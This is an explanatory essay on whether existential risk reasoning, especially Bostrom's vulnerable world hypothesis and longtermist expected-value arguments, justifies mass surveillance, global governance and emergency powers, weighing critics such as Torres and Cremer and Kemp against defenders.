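# Does existential risk reasoning justify surveillance and authoritarian government?

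## What is existential risk reasoning, and why is it accused of authoritarianism?

Existential risk reasoning is a way of setting moral and political priorities that starts from the possibility of humanity going extinct or losing its future for good. The phrase "existential risk" comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, in part to study the subject, and a small academic field has since grown up around it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) write that the field has drawn hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic funding, much of it from technology fortunes, and that its ideas have reached reports by the UN Secretary-General.

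Existential risk researchers ask what it would take for humanity to survive its own inventions. Bostrom, for example, has written that if certain technologies turn out to be possible, civilization would be safe only under constant surveillance of everyone. Critics on the left and the right think such passages justify authoritarian government. Defenders reply that working out what measures a danger would require is different from calling for them.

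### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. Car theft, for example, is a personal loss from which the owner can recover, while a fatal crash is a personal harm that cannot be undone. Existential risks threaten all of humanity with harm from which it could not recover. Such a catastrophe would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

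Because of that second clause, the definition covers some forms of government as well as nuclear war and engineered viruses. Bostrom's catalogue includes a stable, repressive totalitarian regime that rules the globe, and a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and then uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from rebellion. The definition excludes regimes that end. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be "extremely horrible", but it falls outside the category because humanity could eventually recover from it.

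In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reworded the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He still distinguished permanent from temporary oppression, classing "ephemeral global tyranny" as a lesser catastrophe. Later usage has followed him. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a glossary entry on a site for AI safety researchers, lists "permanent global totalitarianism" as an example alongside extinction, and *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that the category includes dystopian scenarios and irrecoverable collapse. By these definitions, a permanent world police state would be a disaster comparable to extinction, so a measure against one existential risk could in principle cause another.

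"Potential" is the most contestable word in the definition. In the 2013 paper, humanity fulfils its potential only after reaching what Bostrom calls technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. If humanity survives but never gets there, he calls the outcome "permanent stagnation" and counts it as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that this puts a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress in the same class as nuclear extinction in the near term, and they doubt that many people would agree. The objection matters politically because, if governments are to protect humanity's potential, their policies will depend heavily on who defines it.

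Nobody can measure the probability of most of these events, so estimates rest on judgment. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically put the risk for the current century at 10 to 20 per cent, and added that such figures depend heavily on subjective opinion.

### Longtermism and the arithmetic of the far future

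The usual argument for putting a small chance of such a disaster ahead of harms that are happening now comes from longtermism. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe it roughly as the view that improving the long-run future is one of today's chief moral priorities. Its supporters give future people the same moral weight as present ones, and think that there could be a great many of them and that present choices can affect whether they live and how well.

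A stronger version makes the far future the most important consideration of all. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend two forms of it, which Thornley sets out in *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*. In the first, effects on the far future matter most in determining how good an action is. In the second, they matter most in determining what people should do. Greaves and MacAskill argue for the second form only for actions, such as donating to pandemic prevention, that require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and break no serious moral constraint. As it stands, their argument therefore does not apply to actions that violate people's basic rights.

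Both forms use expected value, a standard tool for choosing under uncertainty. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives. The method gives startling results when the number of lives is enormous, as Bostrom's best-known example shows.

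Bostrom estimates that a technologically mature civilization, running human minds on computers across the reachable universe, could produce at least 10⁵⁴ years of human experience, a 1 followed by 54 zeros. At a hundred years per life, that comes to 10⁵² lives. He then supposes that this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Now imagine a policy that reduces existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

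10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom's printed version values an imperceptible reduction in existential risk at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. A reader who reworked the sum in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, found that Bostrom had understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. Critics have sometimes misreported the starting figure too, giving 10⁵⁴ as a number of people rather than years. Neither error affects the conclusion, because on either total the reduction is worth more than saving everyone now alive. Bostrom writes that "one might consequently argue" that such a reduction outweighs any ordinary good.

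He reaches a milder version of the result without assuming computers or space travel. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, there are 10¹⁶ lives to come, and reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives.

Bostrom derives a rule of thumb from these sums that he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He says it is not an absolute principle, because there are other moral ends. The sums also rest on assumptions that many people reject, namely that the value of lives can be added up and that a life that never begins is a loss. They further assume that humanity will last a very long time if it survives its present dangers. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at one in five every century, humanity could expect only about five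 more centuries, and the astronomical totals would disappear. Another objection, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that people should not let tiny probabilities of vast rewards dictate how they live. Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most pressing objections to their view, though they tentatively conclude that it fails.

The calculation matters for politics mainly because it is so lopsided. At most a few billion people enjoy privacy, free movement and national independence at any one time, so these goods count for very little if they are weighed against 10³⁰ lives.

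### Kinds of rule and kinds of surveillance

Critics of existential risk reasoning use "authoritarian" and "totalitarian" almost interchangeably, but the words describe different things. An authoritarian government concentrates power, restricts opposition and cannot be removed by free elections, yet it often leaves people's work, faith and family life alone so long as they stay out of politics. A totalitarian government tries to direct all of social life, including these private matters, usually in the service of an official ideology, and it relies on police and informers who reach into homes and friendships. Franco's Spain in its later decades is a common example of authoritarian rule, and Stalin's Soviet Union of totalitarian rule.

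Targeted surveillance picks out particular people, places or materials for a stated reason, while mass surveillance collects information about everyone, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Bostrom discusses both in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the paper at the centre of the controversy. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world order changes greatly. He suggests guarding against some biological dangers by running background checks on staff in certain laboratories and monitoring them, and by having a small number of closely watched companies make synthetic DNA. He says civilization would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" for general protection against inventions that put mass destruction within anyone's reach.

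Mass surveillance would give any government one of the main tools of totalitarian rule, but a state can have that tool without being totalitarian. Democracies also collect data in bulk, and a world government could in theory hold elections. Critics therefore also need to show how a state with such powers would come to use them.

### Three kinds of claim

Much of the dispute is about how to read claims about what survival would require. Suppose a surgeon's husband tells her, "If you had to reach the hospital within five minutes of every call, we'd have to live next door to it." This conditional claim can be true even if the hospital would never require that, and it doesn't commit either of them to moving.

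She answers that living next door would at least save her an hour a day. They now have what philosophers call a *pro tanto* reason to move, one that other reasons may outweigh, such as the rent, the sirens at night or the children's school. One of them can say "We should move" only after the couple have weighed all of this. That is an all-things-considered judgment, and it is the only one of their remarks that recommends anything.

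Moving from one of these claims to the next requires an additional premise. A conditional claim gives a reason to act only if there is some chance that its condition holds, and the reason grows stronger as that chance rises. A reason supports a recommendation only once the costs have been weighed too. Bostrom makes the first two kinds of claim and declines to make the third. He writes that much stronger policing and global governance "would be necessary" to stabilize civilization in a range of scenarios. He calls this a pro tanto reason to support them, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether they would be desirable "all-things-considered", since he has said almost nothing about their downsides.

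Defenders think this restraint answers the accusation. A critic can reply that it counts for little because the same writer has argued in another paper that the smallest reduction in existential risk may be worth more than a billion lives. With stakes that high, a reason that "may be outweighed" starts to seem impossible to outweigh. This reply is weaker than it seems, because the 2019 paper sets its threshold at disasters well short of extinction and doesn't need such large figures. But a reader who accepts both papers could combine their arguments.

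### The charges, and who makes them

Three charges recur.

- **Surveillance.** If a single person might one day be able to destroy civilization, the reasoning justifies watching everybody all the time.
- **World government.** If a single uncooperative state could doom the rest, the reasoning justifies an authority that no state can defy.
- **Emergency powers.** If survival outranks every other good, the reasoning justifies suspending ordinary rights whenever those in power declare that survival is at stake.

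The philosopher Émile P. Torres has made the charge about surveillance most persistently. In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), published under the name Phil Torres in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, Torres asked whether "any means" would be "off-limits" to people pursuing so vast a future, and cited Bostrom's willingness to keep preemptive violence and global surveillance among the options. Bostrom's 2002 paper does defend force, as a last resort, against a state that insists on developing a technology likely to destroy everyone. It also lists surveillance among the technologies that there is a strong "prima facie case" for pursuing. In *Against longtermism*, Torres recalls having published a whole book defending the general idea of longtermism, but now considers it quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world.

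The charge about world government comes mainly from libertarians, especially the investor Peter Thiel, who was once much closer to these circles. Current Affairs notes that Thiel gave the keynote address at the 2013 summit of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with one's money and time and provides much of longtermism's support. A year later, he complained that people spent too little time thinking about AI.

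Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised the danger of emergency powers while working in the field, she at Bostrom's institute and he at its Cambridge counterpart. They warn that the field's dominant assumptions may be especially open to misuse and to "securitisation", which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem legitimate. In a later version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call this "response risk", the chance that the field recommends remedies that do humanity net harm. Unlike Torres, they want existential risk research to continue, with more varied methods and more democratic control over its recommendations.

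Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, rejects Torres's account in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. Balwit accuses Torres of quoting selectively and of treating exploratory philosophy papers as policy advice. The essay lists a global totalitarian regime, maintained by surveillance too effective to escape, among the outcomes longtermists want to prevent. Torres replies in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit got almost everything wrong and was defending her boss's views. Haydn Belfield takes a position between them in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, granting that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but arguing that newer versions of longtermism, most prominently that of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, do not face the same problems.

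## How does the vulnerable world hypothesis lead to surveillance and global governance?

Bostrom's best-known passages on surveillance are part of a longer argument, which begins by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or have both good and bad effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. If the urn holds a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it, and nobody will be able to put it back because people cannot un-invent things.

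### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

Bostrom's main illustration changes one fact in the history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

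Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the idea. Even if he and Albert Einstein had then convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, expelled students would have speculated about the reason, and some would have worked it out. Spies and careless employees would have leaked the secret, and scientists abroad would have discovered it themselves.

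In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments try to confiscate all glass and batteries after the first few cities burn. They enforce the ban with paid informants, police raids on homes and executions on the spot. In his pessimistic scenario, law and order collapse and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb from what is left.

Physics rules out a bomb of this kind, but nobody could have known that before doing the physics. At TED's 2019 conference, its head, Chris Anderson, objected to Bostrom that if nuclear explosions were so easy to start, Earth would have been too unstable for life to evolve (transcript on Amara). Bostrom answered that some things, such as stacking ten blocks on top of one another, are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance.

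### The hypothesis and the argument built on it

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if people keep developing technology, they will eventually gain capabilities that make civilization's devastation "extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits" what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and defines it by three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, because the world has no reliable way to get states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives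 are diverse. Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Semi-anarchic" therefore describes conditions inside states as well as relations between them. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders. They can tolerate that failure because one murderer can do only limited damage.

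Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and output had largely recovered a few years later. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

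The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* finds an early version of the idea in a speech that Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom later gave the idea a precise form. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he judged that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from making civilization vulnerable in this way.

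The 2019 paper does not number its premises, but its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the semi-anarchic default condition.
2. There are four ways to prevent the devastation: restricting technology, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.
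3. Restricting technology and changing motives would give only limited protection.
4. Some of the dangers would come from individuals, whom only preventive policing could reliably stop. Others would come from the choices of states, which only global governance could reliably control.
5. To make policing reliable enough, states would have to be able to watch everyone in real time.
6. A danger might appear too suddenly for anyone to build such a system in response.

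The conclusion is that there is a reason, though one that could be outweighed, to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, perhaps before anyone has identified a particular danger.

The four options in the second premise follow from the wording of the hypothesis. Devastation becomes likely only if technology keeps developing, motives stay diverse, policing stays limited and global governance stays weak. Each option removes one of these conditions.

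### Four ways to draw a black ball

The easy-nukes story is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilization with it. A technology that can do more damage in a single use can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

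This could happen even if no single person were capable of destroying civilization. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they easily could, whatever the penalty. Their motives might be hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000 people, and they would not need to conspire or even know of one another.

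A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, an incentive to cause mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each Cold War superpower had enough well-protected nuclear weapons, many of them on submarines, to retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither could expect to gain by attacking first. If some invention had made submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have escaped almost unharmed. In a crisis each side might have attacked simply because it feared the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war.

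In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each contribute a little to the damage. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and temperatures are set to rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No driver or electricity user could cause such a disaster alone, and each would still have a reason to keep driving and using electricity.

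A Type-0 vulnerability comes from a hidden risk rather than from bad motives or incentives. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, their colleagues had calculated that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom notes that if the mistake had been in that calculation instead, life on Earth would have ended that year.

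He does not consider this a clean example, because the scientists were also racing Nazi Germany and might have gone ahead even if they had known of some risk. He therefore adds a case called "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment that everyone has good reason to think safe starts a process that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists put the chance of this close to zero, but their analysis could be flawed, as the Castle Bravo calculation was.

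### Why restricting technology would not be enough

A complete halt to technological development would prevent all four kinds of disaster. Bostrom rejects it as unrealistic because it would mean ending almost all inventive activity worldwide. He also thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would never reach technological maturity.

Bostrom finds narrower limits more appealing. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy does not justify making the bomb easier to build. His general rule, which he calls differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The rule makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a vaccine is more useful if it arrives before the disease. But it only gives people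 more time, and it cannot solve the problem if destruction permanently remains easier than protection.

The rule also doesn't quite fit the metaphor of the urn, because people can't choose to avoid the black balls if they can't tell a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give a clue to their colour before anyone pulls them out.

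In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. He thinks researchers could do much better with such a map than by feeling the balls in the urn for texture, because they could locate the black ones in advance and leave them there. He offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's policies and acknowledges that a complete one is a long way off.

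### Why changing people's motives would not be enough

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His estimate rests on uncertainty about how destructive a weapon that nobody has invented yet would be. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it may be about as likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could therefore be anything from one to more than a thousand, with each tenfold range about equally likely.

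He does not print the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that 8,000 people would use the weapon, and that a successful effort at persuasion or policing cuts their number to 4,000. This saves civilization only if devastation would have taken more than 4,000 attackers and no more than 8,000. If it would have taken fewer, the remaining 4,000 are still enough. On a scale where every tenfold increase has equal weight, the share of the risk that disappears is

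log 2 ÷ log 8,000 ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent.

The answer is 10 per cent with a thousand would-be attackers and 5 per cent with a million. Bostrom and van der Merwe write in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a magazine version of the argument, that in many cases any one person could devastate civilization, so the risk would fall substantially only if almost nobody anywhere still wanted to.

Motives matter more where fewer people have the power to do harm. Bostrom remarks that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if two nuclear rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. When a dangerous biological technique is new, only specialists in certain laboratories may be able to use it, so screening them more closely could reduce the risk for a few years.

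For disasters that ordinary people cause together, Bostrom considers an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent could be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became so altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt that many, the change would avert only disasters in which the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

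More familiar precautions have gaps as well. Secrecy fails when others can make the same discovery independently, and restrictions on materials fail when the materials are as common as glass. The threat of punishment does not deter people who do not mind dying, and caution in one laboratory or country does not prevent recklessness in another. Bostrom rules these out as general solutions and turns to the two remaining options.

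### Preventive policing and the High-tech Panopticon

In a Type-1 scenario, the police would have to stop people who cannot be deterred and need only common materials to cause mass destruction. Bostrom concludes that states would have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing such an act. How well this would work depends on how long the preparations take and whether an observer could distinguish them from innocent behaviour. He thinks a state that fully used existing technology could already deal with a considerable share of the possible cases.

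Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance could look like. The original panopticon was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from cues such as hand movements and nearby objects.

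When the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that never closes. There a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who carry on after repeated warnings may face arrest. Wearers can take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Encryption does not keep their messages private, because the authorities can see what they type and what appears on their screens.

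The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and the freedom officers are also closely watched. In a footnote, Bostrom sketches a version in which the software sends an anonymous clip to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full feed only if at least ten vote to investigate. He deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name, as he explains in the paper and in a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*.

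Bostrom thinks that falling prices may soon make such a system affordable, and he describes two ways it could come about politically. Societies might drift into it by accepting one convenient form of monitoring after another until the last one completes the system. Or a danger might become so obvious that frightened governments rush to set up universal surveillance.

Frightened governments might also try "preemptive incarceration". Bostrom gives the example of imprisoning anyone when "some set of unreliable indicators" suggests a greater than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city or do something worse. If every prisoner only just exceeded that threshold, about 99 in 100 would be innocent. He predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Bostrom and van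 der Merwe repeat the prediction and say such a policy would involve massive invasions of privacy and violations of civil rights.

The paper's footnotes mention gentler alternatives. A government could bar suspects from obtaining the necessary equipment, or require freedom tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern".

### Global governance and the state that refuses

Surveillance of citizens does little to prevent a danger that comes from their rulers. If two states each had perfect control over their own populations, either could still destroy the other in a first strike that was safe from retaliation. Bostrom suspects such control might even make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people. To prevent these wars, states would need to coordinate reliably, even when they have strong incentives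 to cheat.

If the world had effective global governance, he argues, the problem of a safe first strike would be trivial to solve. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect them as intrusively as necessary to prevent new ones. It might keep an arsenal in case someone built them anyway. Bostrom and van der Merwe equate effective global governance with a singleton, which could be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation between states.

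Severe global warming would also call for global governance, because each state would be tempted to leave the costly cuts to others. It would not require real-time surveillance. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, so governments could penalise polluters afterwards, and it would not matter if a few escaped. Hidden risks like the strangelets fit the scheme less well. By definition, the people involved would go ahead even if perfectly coordinated, because they would believe that the benefits outweighed the dangers. Bostrom says only that policing and global governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities".

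Some dangers would require both surveillance and global governance. If a single malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, even one country that neither kept its citizens under continuous surveillance nor found some other almost perfect safeguard would leave everybody else at risk. Bostrom describes a state that refuses such measures because it values personal freedom too highly, or because its constitution guarantees a right to privacy, as a "delinquent member of the international community".

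Bostrom writes that a state that refused to implement the necessary safeguards would be like a "failed state" whose lack of internal control makes it a haven for pirates and terrorists, even if it were admirably governed in other respects. Other states "certainly would have ground for complaint". He does not say what they could rightly do about it, but he has already said that strong global governance would help where states are reluctant to police their own people.

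The argument supports powers narrower than total control. A state would need to be able to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. A global authority would need to resolve only international conflicts that could end in devastation, and it could leave trade and most other matters alone.

But the argument does not require these powers to have a legitimate origin. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be "theoretically satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in a sufficiently dire emergency. He adds that legitimacy may be desirable for other reasons.

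### Why not wait until the danger appears?

Someone could accept all of this and still think governments should wait, and build surveillance systems and global institutions only if they see a black ball coming. Until then, people could keep their privacy and states could keep their independence.

Bostrom doubts that governments would cooperate in time. Both Cold War superpowers knew they might destroy each other by accident. Scrapping most of their nuclear weapons would have reduced the danger substantially and could have saved humanity more than ten trillion dollars, but after decades of effort they had managed only limited disarmament. A more frightening technology might make governments more willing to cooperate, but it could also give them stronger reasons to cheat.

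A surveillance system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, and there might be very little warning before it was needed. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes an article in the journal *Science*, and a week later a popular blogger explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might then have only days or hours in which to impose "intense social control". In some cases they might need to act before most people could see the danger, because explaining it in detail would teach people how to cause the destruction.

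He therefore considers building the system in advance, with cameras, software and response teams in place, but using it far below its full capacity until an emergency. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and says that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines a government that installs compulsory cameras in homes but switches them on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law scrupulously for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when less scrupulous people took over.

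Bostrom mentions technical safeguards that might reduce this danger, such as a design that works only with the permission of several independent parties. He also argues that building the system early might make totalitarianism less likely overall, since a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a reckless one begun in a panic. He writes that if the project did increase the risk of totalitarianism, that risk "might be worth accepting" for the sake of stability or other benefits.

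### The downsides he lists, and where he would start

Bostrom covers the harms of surveillance and global governance in about a paragraph because he thinks people already know them well. Despots could use better methods of social control to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people with unusual beliefs or ways of living would have no anonymity to protect them. Even without persecution, people who thought everything they said was on the record might become bland and guarded.

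A world government would reduce useful competition and diversity between states. It might also seem less legitimate than a national government because it would be further removed from the people it ruled. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, there might be no rival system left to show that things could be done better. Bostrom adds in a footnote that rulers today rarely gain by killing large parts of their own populations, because doing so would provoke revolts and wreck their economies. An AI police force and robot workers could weaken both restraints.

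Bostrom sets some benefits against these harms. Near-total surveillance could almost eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce the need for harsh punishments. It might also make it easier for strangers to trust one another. Global governance could prevent ordinary wars as well as catastrophic ones and help to solve environmental problems. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to a 2018 draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson found this treatment lopsided and wrote that if Bostrom was going to look for unappreciated benefits of stronger governance, someone should look for unappreciated harms too.

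Bostrom recommends that anyone who wants to act now begin with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely, above all biotechnology. He favours background checks and controls on DNA synthesis. Governments could also track key materials and equipment, require suppliers to know who their customers are, and protect whistleblowers. Funders could consider whether the research they pay for would help terrorists. Governments could spend more on monitoring outbreaks and filtering air, which protect people without giving anyone a new weapon.

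In a TED talk transcribed by Amara, Bostrom suggested making DNA in perhaps four or five places in the world. Laboratories would send in their designs and receive the finished DNA, and the authorities could close these few "choke points" in an emergency. Bostrom and van der Merwe also propose giving the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, more money and the power to verify that its members comply.

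Bostrom warns that measures like these would protect against only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time. He ends the paper by addressing readers who may come to influence how much preventive policing or global governance the world has. He says they should bear in mind that such fundamental changes "may be the only way" to give civilization general protection from what it might invent.

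## Does Bostrom endorse ubiquitous surveillance?

Bostrom never says that governments should build the High-tech Panopticon, but he says that the chance of a vulnerable world is a reason to favour more surveillance. He also comes close to saying that states would have a duty to adopt it if the world turned out to be vulnerable in certain ways. The 2019 paper has many passages where he leans towards surveillance, which critics mostly quote, and many where he holds back, which defenders point to.

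### Where he holds back

Bostrom does not recommend ubiquitous surveillance. To do so, he would have to claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and that surveillance would do more good than harm, and he claims neither. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and says that arguing for it is not a primary purpose of the paper. He writes in the introduction that his discussion will "by no means settle questions about the desirability" of mass surveillance or of a world with a single dominant power. After listing some good and bad effects of both, he offers "no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". In the conclusion he claims to have given only a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other considerations could outweigh.

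Bostrom says little about the objections, partly because they are familiar, but he writes that his silence "should not be interpreted as an implicit assertion that these arguments are weak". He adds that anyone making an overall evaluation would have to include them, but that he is not attempting one.

He also concedes that the remedies could backfire. Better global coordination might make effective national policing less likely, or vice versa. Leaders with powerful surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions that cause accidental disasters, though he thinks they might equally be less prone. Even a system that worked as intended might inspire other governments to build versions without the same democratic safeguards. Someone campaigning for the Panopticon would have little reason to volunteer these concessions, but Bostrom puts them in the endnotes, where few readers will have seen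 them.

### Where he leans in favour

The paper opens with a box titled "Policy Implications". Bostrom may not have chosen that title, since research articles in Global Policy, the journal that published the paper, usually begin with such a box. Still, the title fits poorly with his remark a few pages later that his ideas need further analysis before they could deliver "any definitive policy implications".

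Two of the four points in the box are plain advice. Bostrom tells policymakers not to assume that all technological progress is beneficial, and he writes that "we should use times of relative peace to build stronger mechanisms" for settling international disputes. The point about surveillance describes a requirement without recommending that anyone meet it. Bostrom writes that civilization would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to have a "general capacity" to deal with inventions that put mass destruction within anyone's reach. In the next point, he says that more targeted measures could give partial protection.

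The discussion section near the end of the paper is better evidence for the critics. Bostrom writes there that surveillance and global governance would protect against many kinds of disaster, and that this is "a considerable reason in favor of bringing about those conditions". He says this reason should make people's view of policies that strengthen these powers "more favourable than it otherwise would have been". This is mild advocacy, because he thinks readers should view mass surveillance somewhat more favourably whatever they thought of it before.

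How much more kindly depends on how likely the hypothesis is, because he makes the strength of the reason "roughly proportional" to that probability. Some simple algebra shows what this commits him to. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true and *W* the weight the reason would carry if it were certainly true. Let *C* be the weight of everything else that counts against surveillance, after subtracting its other benefits, such as less crime. Surveillance then comes out ahead only if

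*p* × *W* > *C*.

If *W* is 100 and *C* is 30, the hypothesis has to be more than 30 per cent likely for the reason to outweigh *C*. If *C* is 150, no probability is high enough. Bostrom implies that *p* is well above zero, since he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He also implies that *W* is large, because he sets a high threshold for devastation. But he never estimates *C*, so we can infer that he thinks the reason has real weight, not that he thinks it outweighs *C*.

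Bostrom comes closest to weighing the two sides when he considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly idle. Even if this made totalitarianism more likely, he writes, "it might be worth accepting that risk" to gain a general ability to stop individuals from causing mass destruction. He says only "might", but he doesn't spell out the possibility that the risk isn't worth accepting. The omission is striking because permanent totalitarianism would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition, while the devastation he wants to prevent need not be one.

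Bostrom calculates that if the Panopticon could monitor a person for about US$140 a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks that at this price it would plausibly save money overall by reducing crime, even if no black ball ever appeared.

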